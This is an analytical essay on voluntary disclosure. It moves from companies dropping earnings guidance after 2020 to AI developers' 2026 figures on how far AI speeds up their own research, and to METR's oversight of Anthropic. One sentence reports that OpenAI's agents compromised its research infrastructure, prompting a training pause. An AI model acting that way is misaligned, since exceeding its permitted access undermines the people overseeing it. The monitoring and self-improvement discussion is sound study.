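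Dye's model predicts this when investors can see for themselves why a manager might not have the number. In the spring of 2020, managers hardly needed to prove that they lacked a reliable forecast. In the uniform example, if a shock cuts the chance that the manager is informed from 0.8 to 0.2, the price investors put on a silent firm rises from 30.9 to 47.2.

The earlier evidence suggests that companies can't remove the stigma of stopping just by stopping together. Some of the companies in Chen and colleagues' sample could point to Coca-Cola and others that had stopped, yet the sample as a whole still lost value. During the pandemic, many companies stopped at once, and they also had an obvious reason that had nothing to do with their own prospects. Without such a reason, a wave of stopping might only make investors worry about the whole industry.

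### The companies that did not resume

Hope and colleagues found no company that announced an end to future guidance when it withdrew its existing guidance, so investors were reacting to what looked like a pause. Call, Melessa and Volant (2024), in *Do Firms Get "Stuck" Issuing Quarterly Earnings Guidance?*, asked which companies then stopped giving guidance altogether.

The sample started with 377 companies that had forecast quarterly earnings in at least five of the eight quarters of 2018 and 2019. Removing companies that joined or left the database between 2018 and 2021, and companies that had stopped forecasting before the pandemic, left 312. Of these, 132 kept forecasting and 180 suspended their forecasts in the spring of 2020. By the end of 2021, 110 of the 180 had resumed, including Bath & Body Works, and 70 had not, including Abbott Laboratories.

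The 70 companies that stopped forecasting are more than three times the usual number. In the sample that Call, Melessa and Volant used to study share returns, about 200 companies stopped between 2010 and 2019, or 20 a year. If 20 of the 70 would have stopped anyway, the pandemic allowed about 50 companies to stop, or 16 percent of the 312 regular forecasters.

The other 242 either never paused or went back. Only 16 percent paused and did not return, which is hard to reconcile with Fortune's claim that most chief executives give quarterly guidance unwillingly. Some companies may still have gone back reluctantly, because staying silent after their competitors had resumed would have made them stand out again.

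Call, Melessa and Volant reasoned that trapped companies should have had less to gain from guidance before the pandemic. Guidance can benefit a company by steering analysts towards a profit it can reach, and the 70 stoppers had been worse at this. The correlations in the study imply that they met or beat analysts' forecasts in about 79 percent of quarters in 2018 and 2019, compared with about 87 percent for the companies that resumed, a difference of roughly one quarter every three years. Analysts had also been much less likely to change their forecasts when a future stopper published guidance.

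Investors in the 70 companies that stopped guidance seemed more fixated on quarterly earnings than investors in those that resumed it. Call, Melessa and Volant measured this by how heavily the shares traded in the three days around each earnings report. This evidence is weaker, because the raw difference between the two groups is small enough to be chance and becomes statistically significant only after adjusting for company size, litigation risk and other characteristics. After the 70 companies stopped, trading around their results fell relative to other companies, as critics of quarterly guidance would hope.

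The companies that stopped issuing forecasts had been about as successful at meeting them as the other companies. This contradicts one of the study's predictions, since managers who keep missing their own targets have an obvious reason to stop setting them. It also helps rule out the possibility that the companies that stopped were just bad at forecasting.

Companies with a higher risk of lawsuits were more likely to resume guidance. That seems at odds with the 2021 survey by Call, Hribar and colleagues, in which managers at companies without guidance worried far more about lawsuits than managers who gave it. Hope and colleagues found that high litigation risk also made exposed companies quicker to withdraw guidance. Withdrawing quickly and resuming later both make sense if the greater legal danger comes from leaving investors with expectations that the manager knows to be wrong.

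### What happened to their share prices

If the 70 companies had been hiding bad news, their shares should have done badly once it came out, as happened with earlier companies that stopped forecasting. Call, Melessa and Volant compared each company's return with the whole market's, starting in the month the company first published results without a forecast.

| Months after the first results without a forecast | Pandemic stoppers, mean | Pandemic stoppers, median | 2010–2019 stoppers, mean | 2010–2019 stoppers, median |
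|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5% | −0.7% | −1.2% | −1.5% |
| 1 | +3.9% | +1.3% | −0.6% | −1.3% |
| 3 | +10.4% | +5.1% | −0.9% | −4.1% |
| 6 | +15.9% | +9.5% | −2.2% | −6.4% |

The difference in returns between pandemic stoppers and earlier stoppers is statistically significant from the second month onwards, and was still about 15 percentage points after 12 months. By then, the pandemic stoppers had lost some of their lead over the market. The regression results imply that their average abnormal return at 12 months was about +7 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 9 points. The evidence that they did better than earlier stoppers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they beat the market over a full year.

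It is also unclear how much the returns have to do with stopping. The two groups stopped in very different markets, and many shares that collapsed in March 2020 recovered strongly over the following months. A better comparison would be with the 110 companies that suspended guidance at the same time and later resumed. IR Impact's *To restate or not to restate?* (2021) made a rough version of this comparison for forecasts of 2020 results. It found virtually no difference in share prices over the rest of that year between companies that reinstated their forecasts and companies that did not. So the gains probably reflect the recovery more than any special strength in the companies that stopped. They are still useful evidence that most of these companies weren't hiding a disaster.

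The first row of the table shows that companies that stopped between 2010 and 2019 lost only 1.2 percent relative to the market in the month they stopped, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. That sample includes companies that stopped quietly, whereas the larger losses in the early 2000s were for companies that announced they were stopping. If the penalty for stopping quietly was so small, it is less clear what was trapping the 70 companies. Managers may have expected a larger penalty than they would have suffered, or worried more about a rare, severe fall in the share price than about the average one. A manager with good prospects may fear even a temporary fall, because it can attract a takeover bid or a lawsuit and reduce the manager's pay.

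### Other reasons the companies might have stayed silent

The pandemic may have affected the 70 companies for longer than it affected the others. Call, Melessa and Volant found no significant difference between the two groups in how much they discussed COVID-19 on conference calls, either in early 2020 or in the latest quarter with data. When they counted every company still silent at the end of 2020 as a stopper, companies with greater exposure to the pandemic were somewhat more likely to be silent. The relationship weakened with each later cutoff and had nearly disappeared by the end of 2021. This is what we would expect if the pandemic delayed many companies' return at first but no longer explained which ones were still silent at the end of 2021. Counting words is a crude measure, though, and could miss a company whose managers had stopped mentioning COVID-19 but still couldn't predict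 their costs.

Inertia is harder to rule out. Companies may have been content to forecast every quarter until the pandemic interrupted them, and then seen no need to resume. The team that prepared the forecast may have had other work, analysts may have built their own models, and perhaps nobody complained. Such a company would not have been trapped before 2020. But inertia alone doesn't explain why the companies that didn't resume were the ones that had struggled most to meet analysts' forecasts.

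Einhorn and Ziv's model suggests another reason a pause could turn into an exit. In the earlier worked example, a company that stops disclosing in ordinary times sells for 30.9 in its first silent period. If a public shock has convinced investors that the manager was uninformed last period, the chance that the manager is informed now is only 0.2, and the silent company sells for 47.2. If it stays silent, its price settles at about 45.6, so it never falls to the 30.9 that follows an ordinary stop.

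Real investors probably became suspicious again faster than this. They had watched these companies forecast their earnings for years and would have assumed that managers could do so again once the economy settled. The 70 companies would then have faced a new penalty in 2021, when their competitors were resuming their forecasts and they were not. Nobody has measured that penalty directly. The returns in the table start in 2020, when investors could not yet distinguish companies that had stopped for good from those that were waiting.

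The characteristics in the study explain only a modest part of the variation in which firms stopped. The sample of 70 stoppers and 110 resumers is also small, so the true difference in how often they met analysts' forecasts could be anywhere from about 3 to 13 percentage points. The result still holds when Call, Melessa and Volant use other measures of success with analysts, or move the deadline for resuming to any quarter from the end of 2020 onwards.

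The evidence that these stops were permanent is weak. By the end of 2021, the 70 companies had issued no quarterly forecasts for seven quarters, longer than the four that earlier studies required. But 68 of Houston and colleagues' 222 stoppers eventually resumed, half of them after a gap of more than six quarters. At that rate, about 13 of the 70 would have resumed later. The study also counts only quarterly earnings forecasts, so a company that switched to annual guidance is classified as a stopper, and many of the 70 may have made that switch.

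### How far past disclosure explains present disclosure

The pandemic shows what some companies did when they could stop forecasting with little penalty. Another way to look for a disclosure precedent is to test, over many ordinary years, whether publishing one forecast makes a company more likely to publish the next. This is difficult because companies can keep forecasting even if no precedent exists.

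Suppose half of all companies like forecasting and do it in 90 percent of years, while the other half dislike it and do it in 10 percent. Each company decides every year without regard to what it did before. Of the companies that forecast this year, 82 percent will forecast next year, compared with 18 percent of those that did not. The correlation between one year's decision and the next is 0.64, and all of it comes from lasting differences between companies.

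*Structural State Dependence of Voluntary Disclosure Decisions* tries to separate these differences from the effect of past disclosure itself, which economists call structural state dependence. It uses a quasi-natural experiment and a Bayesian hierarchical model. In a quasi-natural experiment, researchers use an event that changes some companies' behaviour for reasons outside their control, much as a random draw would. If those companies still behave differently later, the earlier disclosure is a likely cause. The Bayesian hierarchical model gives each company its own underlying tendency to forecast. Since a few years of data are little evidence about any one company, the model estimates all the tendencies together and pulls extreme cases towards the general pattern. Researchers can then test whether a company is more likely to forecast in years after it has forecast than its own tendency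 would suggest.

This is how the study estimated that past disclosure explains 70.3 percent of persistence. It also finds that companies are more likely to forecast when they are performing well, and that this link is stronger where past disclosure matters more. Einhorn and Ziv's theory predicts this, because a company needs better news to justify a disclosure that will commit it to further disclosures. *Why Are Voluntary Disclosure Decisions Persistent?* (Kim, Paul and Zhou, 2022) studies the same problem with the same type of model.

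The 70.3 percent doesn't measure how many companies feel trapped, because a company might forecast again not only out of fear of investors' reaction but also because it has already paid for the staff and systems, or out of habit. Investors' learning could also contribute. According to Chicago Booth's account of Zhou's research, *When Companies Start to Disclose, It's Hard to Stop*, investors' views of a company's profitability affect whether it discloses, and its disclosures then change those views. *Disclosure Dynamics and Investor Learning* estimates that about 24 percent of companies would have made different disclosure decisions if investors had already known how profitable the companies were.

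State dependence also means that if publishing makes a company more likely to publish again, not publishing makes it more likely to stay silent. An enforced pause in 2020 should then have led some companies to stop for good, including some that had never wanted to stop. The two studies therefore support each other less than they appear to. Both show that history matters, but only the comparison of the 70 stoppers with the 110 resumers bears on whether the stoppers had already been reluctant to publish, and that comparison rests mainly on how often the companies had disappointed analysts.

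### Other withdrawals, before and after the pandemic

In normal times, companies that withdraw a forecast almost always give guidance again, as 95 percent did in Marshall and Skinner's sample. *Forecast Withdrawals and Reporting Reputation* (2022), the published version of their research, found that managers who had withdrawn a forecast gained credibility once they resumed updating their guidance, while those who had revised the forecast or left a wrong one in place did not. Admitting ignorance seems to earn some trust, although investors mark the shares down at the time. Managers build reputations in a similar way in Beyer and Dye's model. A temporary withdrawal can therefore strengthen a disclosure series.

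Companies also stopped giving guidance on a large scale before the pandemic. Hail, Wang and Zhang note that many dropped their annual earnings estimates after the 2009 financial crisis, citing uncertainty about future cash flows. Companies had another excuse in April 2025, when new American tariffs were announced. Delta Air Lines withdrew its full-year guidance, and CarMax dropped the deadlines for its financial goals. One analyst expected most technology companies, including Apple, to give no guidance that month. Fortune predicted that by the time conditions settled, earnings calls without quarterly guidance would feel normal. FCLTGlobal used the moment to urge companies to give up quarterly guidance.

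The prediction has not come true for large companies as a group. Schwab's *What Is Guidance and How Should Investors React?* reports that 112 companies in the S&P 500 issued earnings guidance for the third quarter of 2025, slightly more than the recent average. FactSet counted 111 for the third quarter of 2026. Many companies responded to the tariffs by changing their forecasts instead of withdrawing them. General Motors, for example, cut its 2025 profit forecast to between $10 billion and $12.5 billion, according to Intelligize's *Guidance "Resets" Gain Momentum in Corporate America*. It is harder for a company to claim it can't forecast its earnings when it can estimate the cost of a tariff than when the government has closed its shops.

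The companies most eager to stop giving guidance may also have used the pandemic to do so in 2020, leaving fewer to stop in 2025. Some companies could still have stopped in 2025 without lowering the total, if others started giving guidance. In March 2026, *Earnings guidance* (Chandler, 2026) cited a news report that more companies were refusing to issue quarterly forecasts, most recently Walmart. To find out whether the tariffs gave companies that felt trapped a chance to stop, researchers would have to track individual companies' guidance through 2025 and 2026, as Call, Melessa and Volant did for the pandemic.

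## What AI developers have published about the speed of their own research

In 2026 several AI developers began publishing a new type of operating number, the research-acceleration figure, for how much AI speeds up or carries out their own AI research. Like Netflix's subscriber count, the figure describes something that has already happened, and only the company has the records to calculate it. However, it lacks the agreed definition that a subscriber count has.

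AI developers have published figures on the share of code that AI writes, the share of research work that AI leads, and the speed at which their models improve. These figures can differ greatly. Suppose a research project takes ten days, with four spent writing code and six spent choosing the experiment, waiting for it to run and interpreting the result. If AI writes 90 percent of the code in almost no time, the project still takes 6.4 days, so the researcher is only about 1.6 times as fast. The improvement of the company's models may speed up by less than that, because it also depends on computing power.

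### Code counts and staff estimates

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures on all of these. Some of the earlier figures came from asking employees how much AI helped them. In one Anthropic system card, the document that accompanies a new model, heavy users of Claude reported a median productivity gain of 2 times and a mean of more than 3 times. In a discussion that wunan started on the forum LessWrong, one participant didn't believe this because an earlier study had found that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

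That study came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. METR also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which assessed the dangers of the company's models and summarised another staff survey. METR (2026) concluded that the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that Anthropic had also relied on internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, which it did not publish.

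Anthropic published more detail in June in *When AI builds itself*. In March it had polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. As of May, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

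Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much more research gets done when researchers produce 8 times as much code. In every standard economic model he tried, a researcher's total output more than doubles if each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. Even if he is right, his result measures the output of individual researchers, not how fast AI models improve.

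Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. If Anthropic counted code the same way as in the previous quarter, output per engineer rose more than fivefold between the two. Estimates of how fast its models were improving stayed near twice the old rate over roughly the same months, so the amount of code is a poor measure of the speed of progress.

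### The August report and its private version

Anthropic's next risk report appeared in August and covered events up to July 15. In the public version, the company reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet" by a factor of 2.

A twofold speedup in AI progress is a warning threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Anthropic plans to have stronger security and much fuller monitoring of its AI development in place by the time it reaches the threshold.

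Anthropic treats the threshold as an early warning of the outcome it most fears, in which AI research accelerates itself and produces the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in computing power within a year, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Part of Anthropic's evidence that it had not fully automated its research came from CoBench, which tests whether a model can diagnose problems that the company's staff had already solved. An unreleased model, called Model 2, diagnosed 62.8 percent of them. Anthropic thought a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 percent.

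METR also saw a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

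The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but readers could not tell whether that guess was 1.2 or 1.95. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the warning threshold.

By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra quotes the phrase from its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. She thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment of Anthropic and did not see the evidence that METR couldn't publish.

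### The share of research that Claude leads

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development AI carries out. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, with levels from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. The levels in between include AI assistance, collaboration and leadership. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises.

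Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It organised them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people carried out each type of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude evaluator assigned each type an automation level.

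By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. AI collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously. The Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, published by KSL, gives the starting point as 1 percent in March.

The index is more informative than a code count because it includes work such as planning and analysis. But a large rise in the share of work AI leads need not mean a large rise in speed. If Claude improves slightly at many tasks it almost led before, they can all move from collaboration to AI-led within a few months, though the time saved may be small. Claude may also misjudge how much of the work it did, and a second copy of Claude could make the same error.

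Anthropic published the index with figures on how it oversees AI agents and divides its computing power. In one sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work, by a conservative count. Reuters reported that Anthropic would publish the measures regularly. Anthropic also said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside it and monitor them.

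### METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models improve

Between August 12 and October 29, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined the company's internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the project.

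METR reported on November 5 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval accounts for error in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or the method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

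Anthropic's public models alone could suggest that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The later, unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. METR dated these models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, which the public normally never learns.

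When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, the estimate for Anthropic fell to 1.4, possibly because the other analysis understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. An unusually slow period before October 2025 would also inflate the ratio. For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year in that period and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. If the normal earlier pace was 12 points a year, the ratio would be about 1.6.

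METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If that share applies to the extra speed, AI alone would multiply the pace by about 1.7. In interviews, researchers gave different explanations. One described trying far more ideas now that each no longer took a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

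### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

The published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and, according to the assessment, described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Helping competitors in this way would be a proprietary cost of disclosure.

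METR could still disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence. The missing material, which METR listed in general terms, included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for a future model. Outsiders therefore know that Anthropic has this information, while they often can't tell whether a company that publishes nothing has it. METR wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

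METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, so its judgment deserves some weight. But it had reasons to be cautious in criticising Anthropic, and acknowledged that objecting to redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

Anthropic also cancelled METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic's published figure of 6 percent for safety still lacks the outside confirmation the check might have provided.

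News coverage left out much of the uncertainty. AP (2026) opened its report with the finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gave the range and the lower estimate of 1.4, and noted that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. It is unclear how well the finding applies to messier work.

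### Why researchers can feel much faster than progress

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra argues that this could be true even if models are improving only twice as fast, although the two figures look inconsistent.

Cotra argues that models improve through more computing power and better methods for using it. The rate of progress is roughly the sum of the growth rates of the two. If each contributed half of the old rate and computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve 3 times as fast to double the rate of progress. If methods contributed two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because some of the acceleration may not come from AI.

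Finding better methods requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery depends on the square root of each:

rate of discovery = constant × √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With no extra computing power, making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Discoveries also become harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, so keeping up the pace takes even more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as productive.

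Cotra's estimate is close to the staff's average of 12, but the match is only weak confirmation. Small changes in her assumptions change the result a lot. If AI has made discovery only 1.5 times as fast, the same formula gives a labour gain of 2.25, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. METR also treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence. Cotra's argument still explains why a developer could truthfully publish either 2 or 12 for the same company in the same month.

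### OpenAI's measures of activity

OpenAI published its figures on September 6, shortly before Anthropic's index appeared. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time by an AI agent. Before June, the ratio had been below 1. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These figures measure effort, so an agent that spends eight hours failing at a task counts as much as one that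 succeeds.

OpenAI measured its research process by counting code and experiments. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI cautioned that its computing power had also grown significantly, which could explain some of the increase. Researchers also posted fewer requests for help in one of the main technical support channels, apparently because they were asking agents instead. High-level planning still made up a very small share of what agents produced.

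OpenAI came closest to measuring output when it tracked how often agents succeeded at researchers' tasks. An AI classifier judged the outcomes and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. The results exclude sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which could overstate the agents' success rates if failures are harder to recognise than successes.

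OpenAI did not estimate how much faster its models were improving. It expected overall progress to lag behind these measures because the tasks hardest to automate would become bottlenecks. It announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

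OpenAI promised to remain transparent about its progress and argued that the law should require AI companies to track theirs publicly. But it gave no date for the next figures. It also said its approach would change as its measurement techniques improved, and that it would balance transparency against protecting proprietary information. OpenAI could therefore replace the ratio of 3.1 with something else and still keep its promise.

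### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The remaining 12 percent is not comparable with Anthropic's 26 percent, because Anthropic's figure covers many kinds of research task and allows for human supervision.

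Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported his comments in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. If new ideas are becoming harder to find, AI could be contributing a great deal even though progress is no faster than before. AI's contribution may also have grown between October and late November. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, so outsiders cannot tell whether DeepMind's estimate has changed or he was describing the same facts more enthusiastically.

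### Which figures have become a series

A publication can show a trend without being part of a disclosure series. Anthropic's index compares August with February, but the company published both values in September. Outsiders won't know whether it will keep publishing the index until later values are due. Companies have published more than one value for several other measures, but they have not always measured or published them in the same way.

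| Measure | Earlier value | Later value | How comparable the values are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's code written by Claude | Over 80%, May 2026 | Over 90%, September 2026 | Probably similar |
| Anthropic's code per engineer, relative to 2024 | 8 times, second quarter of 2026 | Over 45 times, third quarter of 2026 | Doubtful, given the size of the jump |
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own gain | Median of 4 times, March 2026 | Average of 12 times, October 2026 | Poor: different groups, questions and averages |
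| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Same index, with both values published together |
| OpenAI's agent-workdays per human workday | Below 1, before June 2026 | 3.1, mid-August 2026 | Same measure, with both values published together |

Anthropic has commented repeatedly on the speed of its progress, but in different forms. The August report set an upper limit of 2, and in late September the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5. Mowshowitz also cites a figure of about 1.7 from the system card for a Haiku model. These figures are consistent with one another, but readers can't use them to tell whether progress sped up between July and October.

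The way staff estimates are defined has changed the most. The early system card covered heavy users, the March poll covered research teams and compared Mythos Preview with having no AI, and the October polls invited employees to vote with emoji reactions on Slack. The October average also became public through METR's assessment rather than a regular Anthropic publication. A future model report without a staff estimate would therefore not clearly break a series.

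METR warned that models were approaching the maximum scores on many of the benchmarks behind Anthropic's capability index. Once models reach those scores, the index can rise more slowly even if they keep improving at the same pace, and Anthropic then has a good technical reason to replace it.

Anthropic also wrote that it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated to slow down. OpenAI had already paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, after its agents compromised its research infrastructure. When it later restricted work on its Astra model, the computing power devoted to similar models fell by 59 percent in a week, but increased use by other models offset about 85 percent of that drop. A measure of total activity would barely have changed, while a measure of progress on the most advanced models might have fallen sharply.

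## Does the theory explain silence by AI developers?

By switching measures between publications, a developer keeps some freedom to fall silent later. A developer that has published nothing keeps all of it. Einhorn and Ziv's theory suggests why even a developer with impressive figures might value this freedom:

1. A developer that publishes a research-acceleration figure proves that it can measure one.
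2. A developer that can measure the figure now will probably be able to measure it again.
3. If it later publishes nothing, outsiders will suspect it of hiding the new figure.
4. A developer that expects to have an awkward figure one day may therefore do better never to publish the first.

The theory is about companies and investors and was not developed to explain silence by AI developers. Nobody seems to have applied it to them in print, and no developer appears to have given its argument as a reason for silence. The case for applying it therefore depends on how well its premises fit AI developers.

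### What a first figure proves

A developer's first published figure changes what outsiders believe only if they doubted that the developer could produce one, and few people would have doubted it for the simpler measures. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed 14 measures of how far AI research has been automated and what follows from it. They rated staff surveys as highly feasible because most companies already have the means to run them. A developer that has never published a survey could run one next week, so publishing one would reveal little about its abilities.

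The more elaborate measures fit the premise better. Anthropic had to sort thousands of tasks from its own records to build its index, and outsiders could not have assumed that it had done so. But Anthropic also published its exact methods so that other developers could measure the same things, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). This makes it harder for its rivals to claim that they don't know how to measure them, even if they have published nothing themselves.

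A larger difficulty is that developers define these figures themselves. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what Anthropic's 4x productivity estimate meant, and whether it was the company's view or just its employees'. On one reading, it meant that having the AI was worth as much to Anthropic as having staff without AI do four hours of work in every hour, with no burnout. Redwood thought a gain that large very unlikely. Small errors are also hard for outsiders to catch. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a negative answer.

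When a figure becomes awkward, a developer with this much freedom can publish a different one instead of going silent, which managers in Einhorn and Ziv's model cannot do. This makes starting a series safer than the argument assumes, at least until outsiders become as suspicious of a new measure as of a missing one.

### Whether the ability lasts

The argument is stronger for research-acceleration figures because they describe the past. A developer that counted its agents' working hours in August still has the logs in November, so it can hardly claim that events have made the count impossible.

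But a developer that reports only past measurements avoids one of the main worries about earnings guidance, that it will miss its own forecast. Later results would not contradict a statement that AI led 26 percent of its research in August. The developer takes on that risk only if it also makes predictions, as Anthropic did when it told investors that it might soon reach its own warning threshold.

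A developer that stops measuring also loses the ability to measure. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to classify the ways companies obstruct information about risks. One of them is to influence what research the company conducts. A developer that disbands the team behind an index can truthfully say that it has no new value to report. This would be harder with a figure that managers need to run the company, such as the division of computing power between projects.

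### Who would penalise silence

Many AI developers have no publicly traded shares, so investors cannot penalise silence by selling them. A private company's valuation changes mainly when it raises money, and investors in a funding round can ask for the figure in confidence, so a gap in the public series need not worry them. Some developers, such as Google DeepMind, are part of a large listed company, but research speed is only one of many influences on the parent's share price.

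Anthropic should have had the most reason of any developer to fear setting a precedent, since it was about to have public shareholders. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported on November 5 that the company planned to list its shares later that month. Yet it published more than its rivals in the months before. Einhorn and Ziv's model can explain this, because a company about to sell shares benefits from a high current price. But the model can also explain silence before a listing, so neither behavior is strong evidence for it.

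The developers gave reasons unrelated to share prices. Anthropic wanted to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows" while the world considered slowing AI development. OpenAI argued that people need to understand how AI is likely to develop if they are to have a say in it. These explanations also serve the companies' interests, but a developer that wants to influence a political debate may accept setting a disclosure precedent in order to be believed.

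Critics and lawmakers can also penalise a developer, sometimes before it falls silent. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for letting METR investigate, but in the same article endorsed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company for the rest. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, a post on LessWrong, compares the partial openness of OpenAI and Anthropic favourably with the discretion of Amazon, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, but concludes that this calls for less leniency. If developers expect this reaction, publishing the first figure harms them immediately, whatever they do afterwards. This is a simpler deterrent than fear of being penalised for later silence, and the 2026 evidence for it is more direct.

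### When good news for investors alarms regulators

A poor profit forecast is bad news for nearly everyone with a stake in the company, but a high research-acceleration figure may please investors while alarming regulators and showing rivals what is possible. Chan and colleagues describe this conflict for tests that compare AI working alone with people using AI. If people using AI do much better, the result undermines the marketing of AI agents, but if AI does better alone, the result may feed public fears of unemployment or of an AI that improves itself beyond control.

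Since around 1990, economists have modelled companies that face two audiences. In Alfred Wagenhofer's model, for example, a company may withhold very good news that would provoke a rival or regulator. Suppose a developer's value to investors is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, with faster research making it more valuable. Suppose also that regulators impose restrictions costing 60 on any developer that publishes a value above 80, but act only on published proof. A developer worth 90 would then keep only 30 if it published.

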